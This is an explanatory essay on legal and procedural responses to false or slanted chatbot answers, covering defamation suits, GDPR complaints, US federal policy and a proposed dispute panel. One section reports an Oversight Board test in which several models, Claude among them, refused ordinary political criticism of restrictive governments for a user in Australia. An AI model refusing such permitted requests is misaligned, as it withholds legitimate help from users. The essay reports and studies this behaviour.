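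Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110–210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court 87 days after receiving the papers, but the limit was 30. In January 2026 a federal judge therefore sent it back to state court, without ruling on whether Google was liable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure and can point to lost contracts, including one worth $150,000.

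Libel suits against AI companies are still rare. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* counts nine in US courts by June 2026. Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, may not protect these companies. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You* that it doesn't cover text an AI model generates.

### An injunction in Munich

A German court has ordered Google to stop repeating claims that two Munich publishing companies trapped customers in subscriptions. The claims appeared in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The warning behind them was about a different company (UTS, 2026).

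The publishers sent Google a legal letter on February 2, 2026. Google replied from its complaints address that it couldn't process the letter and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the letter, a search still produced much the same answer. On May 28 the court issued a preliminary injunction, which carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, as PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026) reports.

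Google argued that it was only passing on other people's content and that it labelled the summaries as AI-generated. The court rejected both arguments. None of the pages the AI cited made the connection to the other companies, so the publishers had no other author to sue. The court also held that a label doesn't make readers responsible for checking each claim. Google can appeal, and a higher court may rule differently.

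### The European right to correction

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. Someone using this right doesn't have to prove damage to their reputation, unlike a person suing in the US. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The group's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI refused to correct the date, arguing that this wasn't technically possible. OpenAI could block data when a prompt contained the man's name, but that would block everything else about him.

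noyb filed a second complaint in March 2025, after ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked it about himself, that he had murdered two of his children and tried to kill a third. The story included true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and retrain the model. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which had since gained web search to improve its accuracy, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

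Neither complaint has produced a published correction order. National regulators passed both to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* case log shows the first still pending more than a year and a half after filing. noyb's *Annual Report 2025*, published in August 2026, lists Holmen's complaint as pending too.

The move to Ireland also undid the one large penalty. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over matters such as its legal basis for using personal data and its lack of age checks. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, finding that the case should have gone to the Irish regulator before the Italian one decided it, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine*.

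Regulators have achieved more by interrupting a service. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, age checks and a way to opt out of training. In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Individuals can also get promises about later models. In a complaint described in the DPC's *Decision No 3454* (2026), a company told the DPC that it would filter one person's data out of future training runs. Such filtering doesn't correct an existing answer.

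### Why neither law reaches a slanted answer

If a model writes better arguments for legalising assisted dying than against it, nobody can sue for defamation, because the arguments aren't about an identifiable person. American courts also generally don't let a member of a large group, such as a religious community, sue over a false description of the whole group. The GDPR doesn't help either, because a view on assisted dying isn't personal data unless it is about someone.

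Both laws also require something false or inaccurate, and a slanted speech may contain only true sentences. A judge can use court records to check whether the attorney general sued Wolf River, but not to decide how much space an answer should give to disabled people's fears about assisted dying.

The easiest remedy, blocking the chatbot's answers, also works poorly for disputed questions. Meta stopped its chatbot from writing Starbuck's name, and OpenAI offered to block information about noyb's client. That may be acceptable for a private person, but blocking answers about abortion or an election would just be another refusal.

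### The "woke AI" order and federal contracts

The US government has taken up political slant directly, beginning with the models it buys. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking means giving accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
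- Ideological neutrality means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

Much of this resembles OpenAI's objectivity rule or Wikipedia's neutrality policy. But the order's examples of ideology, which include critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, come from one side. If a user asks why mortgage lenders reject some groups more often, a fair answer might include systemic racism as one explanation that researchers defend and others dispute. A supplier worried about its contract might leave that explanation out, which would violate due weight and arguably the order's own first principle.

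In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance for agencies that requires suppliers to give end users a way to report outputs they think violate the two principles. Suppliers must also provide documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. The reporting channel could be useful where the public uses a government chatbot such as America.gov. But the guidance doesn't appear to require a published decision or an appeal, so the channel may work much like an ordinary feedback form. An agency can end a contract over a violation, which gives officials far more influence over the supplier than any user has.

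### The FTC's proposal

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy on chatbots sold to the general public. The FTC argues that a company may be deceiving its customers if it distorts a model's answers for ideological reasons without telling them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC infers what customers expect partly from companies' marketing, which presents the products as tools for getting the best available answer.

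The proposal also targets state laws. Trump had ordered the FTC to explain how consumer law applies when a state requires developers to alter truthful outputs. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the agency singled out Colorado's AI Act, which is meant to prevent discrimination. Under the proposal, developers could not use compliance with a state law as a defence if the steering deceived users.

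A company could avoid the charge by disclosing how it steers its model. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that the company would have to tell users clearly, conspicuously and repeatedly that its model puts certain objectives ahead of what they would otherwise expect. xAI has published Grok's prompts on GitHub, but that probably wouldn't be enough, since few people who read Grok's answers on X will ever look there.

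Nobody knows how the FTC would apply this policy. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) points out that all but one of the policy's examples are hypothetical, and that the exception was an ordinary case about misleading claims for an AI product. A challenger would also struggle to use the policy. The woman with the 400 speeches can show that a model treats two sides differently, but a slant that came from the training text by accident isn't a hidden ideological objective. She can complain to the FTC, but she can't sue under the FTC Act herself or make the agency take her case.

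The docket for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) showed 40 comments on July 20, eleven days before the deadline. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a joint comment on the last day. When the FTC opened the consultation, it didn't commit to a final version or a date for one. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency reads existing law, and a company could contest that reading in court.

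### Disclosure and free speech

Supporters of federal action argue that the public needs to see a model's design choices to judge them. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* recommends that Congress require the largest developers to publish a specification of their models' intended values, along with the results of neutrality tests. The institute argues that the government shouldn't decide where companies set the "ideological dial", but people deserve to know where it is set. With this information, buyers could choose another model, and plaintiffs would have evidence for a lawsuit.

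Some of the institute's evidence is poor. The institute relies on political quizzes, which have the faults described earlier. It also cites an exchange that reads like a joke, in which someone suggested that OpenAI should bias ChatGPT towards "better policies" and Sam Altman thanked him for "the feature request". But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on which way models lean, since a left-wing critic of Grok would benefit from the same documents.

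The free-speech objection is much stronger against rules about the answers themselves. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a state can't interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. That case was about how social media companies select posts, and courts haven't settled how far the same protection extends to a chatbot's output. If it covers a chatbot's answers, an official who punished a company for an unbalanced answer on immigration would have a weak constitutional case.

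The FTC would reply that it punishes deception, and that the Constitution doesn't protect a company that promises a neutral product while secretly favouring a party. This argument works when an answer is plainly false or a hidden instruction proves the intent. On a disputed question, the FTC would first have to decide which answer was accurate before it could find that the company had steered away from that answer. Vague rules can also change answers without enforcement, because a company that can't tell what officials will call ideological has reason to guess what they like and adjust its model's answers to match.

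The government has more freedom as a customer and can refuse to buy a biased model for its own staff. But companies often sell the same model to everyone, so a change made to win a federal contract could alter the model's default behavior for people with no connection to the government. A supplier could limit this by putting the changes in a system prompt used only in federal products.

### Models that avoid criticising restrictive governments

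Governments may influence models without giving orders. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, a partly independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, published a test of ten commercial models, including some from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Board made seven requests in English as a user in Australia. Each asked for political criticism, such as a pamphlet, a limerick or reasons to join a protest. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes the results.

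Overall, the models were much more likely to criticise authorities in places such as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States than in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the law restricts such criticism. Claude, for example, wrote pamphlets against Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

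This is a kind of mirrored test that changes the country instead of the political side. Seven requests are too few to show how the models treat political criticism in general, and a combined result can hide large differences between models. But the results for the Australian user are harder to explain by legal risk. A developer might reasonably worry about helping someone in Bangkok break Thailand's law against insulting the king, but someone in Brisbane doesn't face the same risk at home.

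The board couldn't determine the cause. It suggested that the models may have picked up biases from their training data, or that companies may have weighed their legal risks. A study published in Nature in May 2026 supports the first explanation for other languages. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it generally isn't considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the chatbots, but domestic censorship can still shape the text that models learn from.

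### Official pressure on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has faced more direct demands. In April 2025 Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney in Washington, questioned the Wikimedia Foundation's tax-exempt status and accused it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda. That August two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, James Comer and Nancy Mace, opened an inquiry into organised efforts to manipulate articles, including those about Israel. They asked for records of the work of Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee and for the names, IP addresses and other identifying details of editors it had disciplined.

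Congress has a legitimate interest in foreign propaganda, and editors themselves have found organised manipulation. The request for names is harder to defend, because editors who expect a congressional committee to learn their identities may avoid articles on Israel even if they have broken no rules. The Foundation told Martin that volunteers write the articles under policies requiring neutrality and reliable sources. It told reporters that it welcomed the chance to answer the committee's questions.

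Turkey went further and blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 over passages linking the state to militant groups in Syria. The Wikimedia Foundation went to court rather than remove them, and Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled in December 2019 that the block violated freedom of expression. Access returned the following month, after almost three years.

In India, the news agency ANI sued the Foundation in 2024 over an article that reported accusations that the agency spread pro-government propaganda. The Delhi High Court sought the identities of the article's editors, and the Foundation arranged to deliver the court papers to them itself to keep their names private. The Foundation took down a separate article about the lawsuit after the court ordered it to, but India's Supreme Court overturned that order in May 2025.

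The Wikimedia Foundation can resist government pressure partly because it doesn't write Wikipedia's articles. An official who wants an article changed has to persuade volunteers in many countries, and any change will show in the page history. An AI company can change a default answer with one edit to an unpublished prompt, and it may also want government contracts. Officials therefore need much less pressure to change a chatbot's answers, and the public is less likely to notice.

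### When a legal route becomes a means of control

Wolf River's lawsuit and the House inquiry both pressure an organisation over what it publishes. But Wolf River has to prove its claim to a judge with no stake in the result, and Google can answer and appeal. Anyone with a similar loss could bring the same case, whatever their politics. In the House inquiry, the politicians who made the accusation also chose the questions and asked for the names of people on the other side.

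The order on "woke AI" has elements of each. A federal worker could use the reporting channel to complain about a slant in either direction. But the administration that wrote the list of suspect ideas also controls the contracts and has an interest in how models describe its policies. A future president could replace the list with concepts that conservatives favour and keep everything else. A fair test for people who support the order today is whether they would accept that version too.

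A safer law would regulate how developers handle challenges, not what answers their models give. It could require developers to publish their current rules, keep a dated record of changes and give reasons when they reject a documented complaint. If it also required them to record requests from officials, outsiders could see when a government had asked a developer to change a default. Developers would still decide how their models discuss disputed questions such as assisted dying, but they would have to defend those decisions in public.

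## A dispute procedure for a model specification, tested on one case

If a law required developers to give reasons for rejecting a complaint, they would still need a fair way to decide it. Wikipedia is the obvious source of procedures to copy, though some of them depend on conditions that an AI company can't reproduce.

### Where the Wikipedia comparison fails

A chatbot has no single public text, so two people who disagree about its stance first have to work out what it usually says. To do that, they have to sample its answers, and the losing side can dispute the sample.

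Any Wikipedia editor can carry out a decision reached by consensus, and normally no owner overrules it, but an AI company can refuse to act on an outside panel's decision. Cohen and Suzor point out that even companies that invite public input keep the right to judge which recommendations are feasible.

Retraining a model also takes longer to reverse than a Wikipedia edit, so a developer should want stronger evidence than a Wikipedia editor would before making a change. Chatbots have no equivalent of a public page history, so outsiders can check an old answer only if someone saved it.

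An AI company could use the rest of Wikipedia's procedure. Anyone can start a dispute, the two sides argue in public, an uninvolved person weighs their arguments against a published rule, and the losing side can return with new evidence. The company would have to pay the people who decide, though, since even Wikipedia can't find enough volunteers to close its requests for comment.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists five ways in which a right to challenge an automated decision can fail. The woman who tested 400 speeches on assisted dying faces one of them, because she has evidence but no forum to take it to. A forum alone wouldn't be enough, because its reviewers might have no standards to follow, or a successful challenge might not lead to a correction. Social media companies already have outside reviewers, and the hardest of these problems for them has been making corrections after a successful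 challenge.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board took its first cases in October 2020. Users can ask the Board to review Meta's decision on a Facebook, Instagram or Threads post after Meta rejects their appeal. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Of the 65, 31 were only summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses itself after the Board shortlists a case.

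The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions in around 90% of the 53 cases it decided in 2023, according to its *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* (2024). The Board chooses which cases to hear, so this figure doesn't show how often Meta's decisions are wrong overall. Because the Board decides so few cases, it can help most users only by getting Meta to change a rule.

Meta's Oversight Board has sometimes persuaded the company to change its rules. Meta used to remove many posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other. In 2024 the Board recommended allowing it unless a post praised those people or showed signs of violence, and Meta adopted most of the advice. Afterwards, the Board counted 19.5% more posts per day that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. The comparison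 covers different months, so events in the news may explain some of the increase.

Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to reply within 60 days to the Board's recommendations about its rules. A model's default stance affects everyone, so under the same system a challenge to one would lead to a recommendation rather than a binding ruling.

The Board reports that 74% of its 317 recommendations to Meta have been implemented, are in progress, or describe things Meta says it already does. Published information shows that Meta fully implemented 60 and partly implemented 47, together about a third of the total. Meta declined 46 and left out or reframed another 26.

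The Board's funding is another weak point. Meta pays through a trust and can't take back what it has committed, but the funding currently runs only through 2027. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* also acknowledges that the Board relies on Meta for information. In a case about posts on abortion, for instance, the Board asked Meta to publish data on the accuracy of its enforcement, and Meta hasn't done so.

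*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) proposes bodies like the Board for AI companies, with irrevocable funding, fixed terms for members and published decisions that serve as precedents. It cites Suzanne Nossel's complaint that Claude's constitution has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise users' rights. Yoshino, Lemos and Nossel all sit on the Board, as does Nicolas Suzor, so they have some stake in seeing its approach spread, which it hasn't so far. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that no other company has publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

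### The European Union's dispute bodies

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people can take a dispute with a social media platform to a certified outside body. Users generally pay nothing, the platforms cover the costs, and the decisions aren't binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine such bodies in eight countries.

These bodies handle far more cases than the Oversight Board does. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and decided over 10,200, taking 65 days on average, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where it could review the content. In the remaining decisions, 72% of the total, the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the user won by default.

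Winning a dispute often changed nothing. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three groups that campaign against hate speech, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Compliance differs widely between companies. Eder and colleagues report that cases at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, ended in line with its recommendation almost 90% of the time for TikTok but only about 13% for Meta. Two of the five writers work for User Rights. An earlier figure from RTÉ has Meta implementing around half of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions by August 2025, but it counts only the cases where Meta responded.

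The centre agreed with 31% of complaints that a platform had left up misinformation, compared with 70% of complaints that it had left up hate speech. Misinformation may be harder to judge than hate speech, or the platforms' rules on it may be narrower.

These bodies mainly check whether a platform followed its own rules. That would help someone whose chatbot breaks the model specification, but not someone who thinks the specification is unfair. Default wins would also work badly for models. A platform can restore a deleted photo without further discussion, but if an AI company ignores a challenge, someone still has to work out the right answer.

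### Deciding by precedent

A ruling on one answer has to guide the model on thousands of similar questions. Developers usually try to guide models with general rules, but *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that even people find it hard to apply written rules consistently to new situations. Courts supplement rules with precedents, and some researchers want to do the same for AI.

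In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried the first steps on legal advice. They collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum, and held workshops with 20 legal experts to learn which details should affect a chatbot's reply. For a question about a mobile game company that sells user data, the experts wanted to know where the company operated and whether children played its games. GPT-4 then wrote variations of the question that changed one detail at a time. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful five kinds of response would be, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts.

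A precedent on assisted dying might begin with a woman asking whether her dying father should be allowed to end his life. Variations could change the country, whether he can still consent, and whether she wants information or a debate speech. A panel could then record which answers are acceptable in each version.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this method with written constitutions for AI. A judge gives reasons, which help later judges see how a new case resembles an old one. A repository of approved answers without reasons would leave a developer guessing which details mattered. But precedent can also bind later decision-makers to rulings they think are wrong. Caputo has begun working with the case repository researchers, but none of them has shown that a commercial model trained this way treats disputed questions more fairly.

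### The procedure

The procedure below combines these parts with methods from earlier sections. No company uses it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes a paid panel, funded in advance through a trust, whose members the company can't dismiss.

Two other proposals would fill gaps in the procedure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for short published deadlines, a duty to answer substantial points, and a public register of appeals and the resulting rule changes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes that a challenger should have to show a possibility of error serious enough to justify a review.

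| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Filing | Any person or group submits dated prompts and answers, and names the rule that the answers break or the rule that should change. The panel merges filings that make the same argument. |
| Threshold | The panel reruns a sample of the prompts. The case proceeds if the results show a serious possibility of error, or if the company doesn't respond within 30 days. |
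| Type of question | The panel decides whether the dispute is about a settled fact, an open empirical question, values or a name. |
| Decision rule | For facts, named specialists assess the evidence and how much support each view has. For values and names, people from opposing camps rate the possible answers. |
| Reasons | Within 90 days, the panel publishes its ruling, its replies to the main objections and a set of example cases. |
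| Change | Within 60 days, the company adopts the ruling or publishes its reasons for refusing. |
| Test | Outsiders test the changed model on prompts the company hasn't seen, including some on other subjects. |
| Appeal | A different panel hears claims that the first one misclassified the question, ignored evidence or broke the procedure. |
| Review date | Each ruling on an open empirical question expires after a year unless the panel renews it. New evidence can reopen it sooner. |

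The procedure has deadlines because people who challenge automated systems can wait years. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists disputes that ended within a year and one, over home care in Idaho, that had lasted more than 14 years.

Panels would also have to manage their workload. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) suggests a limit of three challenges per person per round, with a somewhat higher limit for people from underrepresented groups. Such a limit won't stop a campaign with thousands of members, so merging duplicate arguments matters more.

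The company keeps its veto, which is the procedure's biggest weakness. But a developer is responsible for what its model does and may have a good reason to refuse, such as a legal or safety problem that the panel missed. Refusing publicly, with reasons, is at least harder for the company than ignoring a feedback form.

### The origin of COVID-19

The virus that causes COVID-19 may have reached people from an infected animal or through an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan. Expert and official opinion has changed several times since 2020, so the question is a hard test for any dispute procedure. Suppose the panel had existed the whole time, and people had used chatbots in 2020 as they do now.

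Someone might have objected in April 2020 to an answer that called the laboratory theory a conspiracy theory. In February, 27 scientists had condemned such theories in The Lancet. In March, Kristian Andersen and four colleagues had written in *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* that they didn't find any laboratory scenario plausible. A panel that relied on leading journals would probably have considered the matter settled and rejected the challenge.

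That would have been a mistake, even if the virus did come from an animal. Nobody had found the animal, and no independent team had examined the laboratories' records. The panel should call a question settled only if someone has done an investigation that could have shown the accepted view was wrong, as researchers have for vaccines and autism. Under that test, the panel could have ruled in 2020 that an animal source was the majority view but the question was open.

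Wikipedia's editors were slow too. A request for comment in February 2021 found no consensus on whether the laboratory theory was a conspiracy theory or a minority scientific view. In May 2021 editors decided that the origin of a disease doesn't automatically count as biomedical information, for which Wikipedia requires especially strong medical sources. That made it easier to cite good journalism on the subject. The panel's ruling on what type of question it is considering could matter just as much.

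On May 14, 2021, 18 scientists argued in a letter in Science that both theories remained viable. A second challenge filed that day would easily have passed the threshold, and the panel would have had until mid-August to rule. Facebook had been removing claims that the virus was man-made, and it stopped within two weeks of the letter. A company can act faster than a panel, but Facebook had also made the original rule without a panel.

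The procedure could also have led to a change too early. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that COVID-19 was more likely to have a laboratory origin than a natural one. A challenger could have demanded the next day that chatbots do the same. But the agency didn't publish new evidence, and US intelligence agencies had been divided since 2021. The panel should treat an unexplained official judgement as one opinion, to be attributed to its source. It could require chatbots to mention the CIA's view and the agency's low confidence in it, without presenting that view as the most likely explanation.

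Wikipedia's editors were stricter and decided in October 2023 to keep similar findings by the FBI and the Department of Energy out of the introduction to the article on the theory, because the findings would receive undue weight there. That kept official opinion from crowding out research, but someone who read only the introduction wouldn't have learned that the agencies disagreed.

In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source. It couldn't rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China hadn't shared information the group had asked for. In a survey the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute completed in 2024, 168 specialists gave a natural origin a 77% chance on average, and about one in five thought another origin at least as likely. The respondents may not be typical of their fields, but the results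 suggest that the laboratory theory is a significant minority view.

On this evidence, a fair default answer would say that most specialists favour an animal source, explain why some suspect the laboratory, and mention the missing records. By that standard, Larry Sanger's complaint that Wikipedia dismissed the laboratory theory looks fair, but his rule of equal space would overstate the theory's support.

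Someone who files a challenge must first find out how current models answer this question, because no public archive seems to track their answers. Suppose she asks one model 40 versions of the question, five times each, and 170 of the 200 answers resemble the fair one, 24 give both theories equal support and 6 treat the animal source as proven. If the 24 are scattered at random across the versions, the panel might dismiss the case. If they all come from questions that contain the words "lab leak", the model is probably reacting to the phrase, and the panel should hear the case.

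The procedure depends on someone filing a challenge, and in 2020 perhaps nobody qualified would have. Some scientists later said they had kept their doubts quiet that year because they didn't want people to associate them with Donald Trump. Letting people file under a pseudonym might have helped. The panel also has no power over a company that never agreed to take part, and its rulings can't replace the records that China has withheld.

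### Letting users choose a viewpoint

A simpler solution might be to give each user the viewpoint they want. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andrew Hall rejects quiet personalisation, in which a model guesses a user's politics from earlier chats. He built an app that first gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of openly ideological ones. Users know each answer's slant and can compare it with others. The company also doesn't have to decide which side is right.

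But Hall's app still needs a neutral answer to show first, and he based it on instructions that AI companies had written for their own models. Someone also has to choose which groups the menu includes, and one reader of his post asked why it left out social democrats and Greens. Hall suggests that companies could let political groups write the answers for their own side. That would probably make the answers more faithful, but it wouldn't settle which groups to include.

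Most users may not want a partisan answer. In Hall's research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers best. Stray and colleagues found a small preference for answers written for the reader's own side, so the evidence is mixed. Adding a menu to a fair default makes sense for questions about values, such as assisted dying, but less so for the origin of a virus, which doesn't depend on the reader's politics.

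### Switching to another model

People who dislike one model's answers can also switch to another. This needs no panel, and no lobby can capture it. If enough customers left over a slanted answer, the company would have a strong reason to fix it.

However, people can't switch models over a slant they haven't noticed. Competition may also reward slant, because people tend to like models that agree with them. Research that Hall cites suggests these models leave them less informed. The option to switch also doesn't help a student whose school has chosen the chatbot, or someone who uses America.gov.

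Competing models can also share a fault. In the Oversight Board's test of political criticism, the models together refused more than twice as often when the target was a repressive government, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). Customers' switching between models would still make a dispute procedure work better, because a company is less likely to use its veto if it expects to lose customers over a published refusal.

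### Declining to take a position

A company could instead have its models stay out of disputed questions. The best argument for this is that nobody elected the company, and one business shouldn't influence millions of people's opinions on abortion or war.

But someone has to decide which questions count as disputed, and that decision can favour one side, as when America.gov refused to say who won the 2020 election. Hall also doubts that blanket refusal would last, because users dislike it and companies want their models to be helpful.

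A narrower version is more reasonable. A model can decline to give its own verdict on assisted dying and still explain both sides' best arguments and the facts each side would rather leave out. It can also decline to say where COVID-19 began, as long as it tells the user which explanation most specialists favour and why they can't be sure.
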